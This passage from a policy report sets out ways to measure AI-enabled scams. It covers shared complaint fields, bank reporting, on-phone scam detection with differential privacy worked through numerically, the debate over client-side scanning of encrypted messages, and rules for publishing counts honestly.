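Reference numbers would make it possible to link reports of child sexual abuse, as well as fraud, to convictions. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) write that Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports of child sexual abuse from the American clearinghouse in 2021. It sent 20,038 of them to local police, where they started or contributed to investigations. More than 6,500 people were arrested or interviewed voluntarily that year for child abuse offences, but Levy and Robinson, who worked for Britain's cyber security and signals intelligence agencies, couldn't say which reports had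 led to convictions because nobody had the data to connect them.

Agencies also need to use the same fields, or answers will be lost when they share complaints. The FTC's Sentinel database takes in complaints from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the bureau has no separate field for the amount lost, so the sum appears only in the complaint's text. The FBI doesn't pass on complaints filed on behalf of a business. If only some contributors ask about AI, the database must record "not asked" separately from "no". Otherwise, adding a new contributor that doesn't ask would make the share of AI cases appear to fall.

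Progress in the United States has been slow. GAO recommended in 2025 that the three agencies agree on a definition of a scam, harmonise their data and publish a joint estimate. In 2026 it testified that there was still no common definition or single estimate. According to National Mortgage News' *Watchdog says FBI should lead coordinated anti-scam strategy*, GAO suggested data fields including scam type, amount lost and payment method, none of which would show whether the scammer used AI.

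### From bank files to public statistics

Bank reports can reach public statistics in several ways:

- **Through a financial intelligence agency.** Suspicious activity reports are confidential, but FinCEN could publish a quarterly count of those with its deepfake tag, divided into attacks on banks and deception of customers.
- **Through a trade association.** UK Finance's figures on where scams begin reach the public this way, which works well as long as the banks all agree on the categories.
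- **Through a public centre.** Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre combines bank data with complaints from the public, so its staff can look for duplicates.
- **Through the customer.** The bank tells the victim to file a complaint, and most don't.

Banks could offer to send scam victims' complaints to federal agencies. In Gallup's survey, 55% of victims told their bank, but federal agencies heard about 13% of scams. If half of the victims who told their bank had accepted such an offer, the agencies would have heard about at least 27%. The bank could also supply the exact amount and the receiving account. Because complaints would more than double even if the number of scams stayed the same, the agencies should publish forwarded complaints as a separate series.

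A small office may find it easier to ask each bank for a quarterly table without names. The table would show the number and value of confirmed scams by first contact channel, how many customers staff asked about AI, and what those customers said. Bank staff already phone customers about suspicious payments, so the extra question would take a few seconds.

### Counting on the phone

Google's *Use Scam Detection* explains that newer Pixel phones can analyse calls with an on-device AI model and warn the user if the conversation resembles a scam. The feature is off by default, and Google warns that it doesn't catch every scam. The phone doesn't store the call's audio or transcript, or send either to Google. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the feature is available on Pixel phones in 12 countries and is coming to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in the United States. Google's *New AI-Powered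 Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a similar feature for text messages.

These features protect users but produce no public count. They also look for scams in general, so a scammer's human voice would set off the same warning as a cloned one. A separate Google feature aimed at voice cloning flags calls that pretend to come from one of the user's contacts. It works only if both people use Google's phone app. It checks who is calling rather than whether the voice is synthetic, so it would probably have missed the call to Deborah Del Mastro, which came from a number that shared her area code.

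A phone could count the warnings and send the number to a statistics office, but then the office would know who had received scam calls. Differential privacy solves this by adding random noise. A counting method is differentially private if changing one person's true answer can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the designers choose. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

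Suppose each phone is asked whether it flagged a cloned voice this year. The phone simulates a coin toss and, on heads, sends the true answer. On tails, it tosses again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. It therefore sends "yes" 75% of the time if the true answer is yes and 25% of the time if the true answer is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

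A single reply reveals very little. If 0.5% of phones have flagged a clone, a "yes" from a particular phone raises the chance that it is one of them from 0.5% to only 1.5%. But the office can still estimate the total, because it knows how the coins behave:

**estimated true yes answers = 2 × (yes replies − number of phones ÷ 4)**

With 100,000 phones, of which 500 have flagged a clone, the office should receive about 25,250 yes replies and estimate 2 × (25,250 − 25,000) = 500 cases. But because coin flips vary, the estimate could easily be off by 540 either way, which makes it useless. With 10 million phones and 50,000 true cases, the error is about 5,400, or 11% of the true count. The method works well for a phone maker with millions of users but poorly for a research group with a few thousand.

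A more accurate version for smaller groups uses secure aggregation, in which phones scramble their answers so that the office can read only the sum. The phones therefore need to add only enough noise to protect the sum. At the same ε, the published total would usually be within three of the true 500. But this version requires more complicated software, and outsiders have to be able to check that it works.

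Privacy loss adds up when phones report repeatedly. Twelve monthly replies with the coin method allow a ratio of up to 3¹², or about 530,000, which gives hardly any protection to someone whose true answer is the same every month. An office should therefore fix a total ε for each person in advance, and collect answers quarterly or yearly if monthly collection would exceed that total.

Noise doesn't correct the detector's mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags a clone on 1% of phones each year, the group of 100,000 would produce about 995 false flags along with the 500 real ones. To measure both false flags and missed clones, the office needs volunteers who let investigators hear some of the flagged calls and a random selection of unflagged ones. Because the design stores no audio, volunteers would have to choose a separate setting that keeps recordings. The phones should also send the number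 of calls they checked. People who turn on scam detection may be unusually worried about scams or own newer phones, so the total describes them and not all adults.

### The dispute over scanning encrypted messages

The same technology could inspect messages on a phone before the app encrypts them, or after it decrypts them. This is called client-side scanning, and governments have mainly considered it as a way to find child sexual abuse material. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a report by 14 security researchers, make the best-known case against it. They argue that encryption achieves little if software has already searched the message, and that scanning everyone's phone amounts to bulk interception. They also argue that:

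- Only policy prevents a government from extending the search from abuse images to other material, and users can't check what the software is looking for.
- The scanner adds a weakness to every phone, which hostile states, criminals or abusive partners could exploit.
- Offenders who understand the scanner can evade it.

*Bugs in our Pockets* contrasts such scanning with antivirus software, which also searches a device but does so to protect its owner.

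Levy and Robinson disagree, and found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. They argue that a false match is unlikely to lead to an investigation because several independent checks come before any referral to the police. To prevent scanning from expanding to other material, they suggest that child protection groups in different countries could agree on a common list of images, with cryptographic proof that the scanner uses nothing else. They accept that the legal and policy problems are probably harder than the technical ones. They also concede that offenders who trade images may alter their apps to evade scanning, but argue that a child whom an adult is grooming has no reason to do so.

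Error rates are another point of disagreement. A September 2025 letter from about 500 scientists, quoted by the campaigner and former member of the European Parliament Patrick Breyer (Breyer, in *‘Danger to Democracy’*), warned of "unacceptably high" error rates across hundreds of millions of users. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied to similar criticism that the flood of false matches people had predicted for PhotoDNA, an older tool that looks for known abuse images, never came. That is a good answer for known images, but it is less convincing for material that no database contains, which software has to judge by its appearance or wording. Fraud is in this harder category because a scammer can write a new message for every victim.

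The EU is still negotiating permanent rules on scanning private messages for child abuse material. An interim regulation lets companies search unencrypted messages until April 3, 2028, but excludes end-to-end encrypted ones (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026). Negotiators had provisionally agreed to keep that exclusion in the permanent law. But the German Bar Association warned that the Irish presidency of the EU Council wanted to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages, which could allow client-side scanning (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, December 2, 2026). The negotiators planned to finish on December 8. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed a new letter against indiscriminate scanning. Child protection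 groups want a lasting legal basis for voluntary detection (Internet Watch Foundation, *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children*, 2026).

An office that just wants to count harm can avoid most of this dispute because it needs only a sample. A few thousand volunteers can be enough to estimate a rate, whereas police who want to find every offender have a reason to search every phone. False matches also matter less in statistics, because an office that knows its error rate can subtract the expected number of false matches from a total. The harm a false accusation does to a person can't be corrected this way.

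Surveys, complaint forms, bank tables and honeypots don't access encrypted messages, and data donation involves only messages that a user chooses to share. Levy and Robinson describe another design that avoids much of the conflict between monitoring and privacy. A language model on the user's phone looks for signs of grooming, warns the potential victim and encourages them to report the conversation, but the user decides whether anyone else sees it. A similar model could look for signs of fraud, and the office could count the reports.

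Noisy totals from phones are harder to classify. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), an analysis of privacy technologies, argues that client-side scanning still creates a mass flow of information from every citizen to the police. Even a phone that sends no alert reveals that its scanner found nothing. Differential privacy hides both results, but it doesn't prevent a software update from giving the scanner a new target. An opt-in feature that warns a phone's owner about scams is close to the antivirus software that Abelson and colleagues accept, but a compulsory one would raise all of their objections.

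### Comparing the designs

| Design | Channels covered | Denominator | Checking that AI was used | Privacy cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim survey | Any, if the victim noticed the harm | All adults | None beyond victims' impressions | Low | Months |
| Survey with a checked subsample | The same | All adults | Good for voices, pictures and video that people kept, poor for text | Medium | Several more months |
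| Donation panel | Chats that donors share, without phone calls | Consenting users of the service | Good for pictures and voice messages | High, including for donors' contacts | Weeks to months |
| Honeypot numbers | Calls and texts to random or listed numbers | Phone lines | Good, from full recordings | Low | Days |
| Common complaint fields | Any that complainants describe | None, only people who complain | Weak, unless investigators follow up | Low | Months |
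| Bank tables | Any that led to a payment | Bank customers | Weak | Low | About a quarter |
| Noisy totals from phones | Calls or messages that the phone checks | Phones with the feature on | Depends on the detector | Low per person, but disputed | Days to weeks |

For the regulator's question, the survey with a checked subsample should come first, because it is the only design here that uses all adults as the denominator and checks some cases for AI. Common complaint fields are cheap enough to add at the same time. The office can then fill gaps according to its concerns, with a honeypot for robocalls before an election or a donation panel for fakes that circulate in group chats. A small office can't rely on phone totals, because they need a phone maker's cooperation.

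None of these designs is good at finding sexual deepfakes that the victim doesn't know about. For those, the office should copy Thorn and ask teenagers what they have seen.

### Rules for publishing the results

The office should state which channels each figure covers, in the same sentence or table title. "Scams in 2027" is a bad title for a count of fraudulent texts that customers of one phone company reported. The office should also name any missing channels, because readers will otherwise assume that the total includes them.

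Before collecting any data, the office should also work out the lowest rate of harm that the design could detect, and it should publish that figure. For a sample that finds no cases, the rule of three gives the limit. For a survey, false answers often set a higher limit, however many people take part. The office should do the same for trends. A survey with 6,200 people per wave can miss a 50% rise, so when the office reports "no significant change", it should state that only a doubling was likely to show up.

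When an office does not observe a harm, it should not report that the harm is absent. Suppose the 620 donors share their WhatsApp groups for three months and investigators find no cloned voice messages. The office could not conclude that such messages are not a problem on WhatsApp. It could write, "We found no cloned voice messages in the groups that 620 volunteers shared between March and May. As many as 0.5% of people like these volunteers could still have received one. We did not examine one-to-one chats or phone calls."

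The upper limit needs the same care, because a reporter could turn it into "up to 800,000 cloned calls a year" when the honeypot recorded none. The limit is that high because the office had so few lines. With 10,000 silent lines instead of 1,000, it would fall to 80,000 even if scammers behaved the same way.
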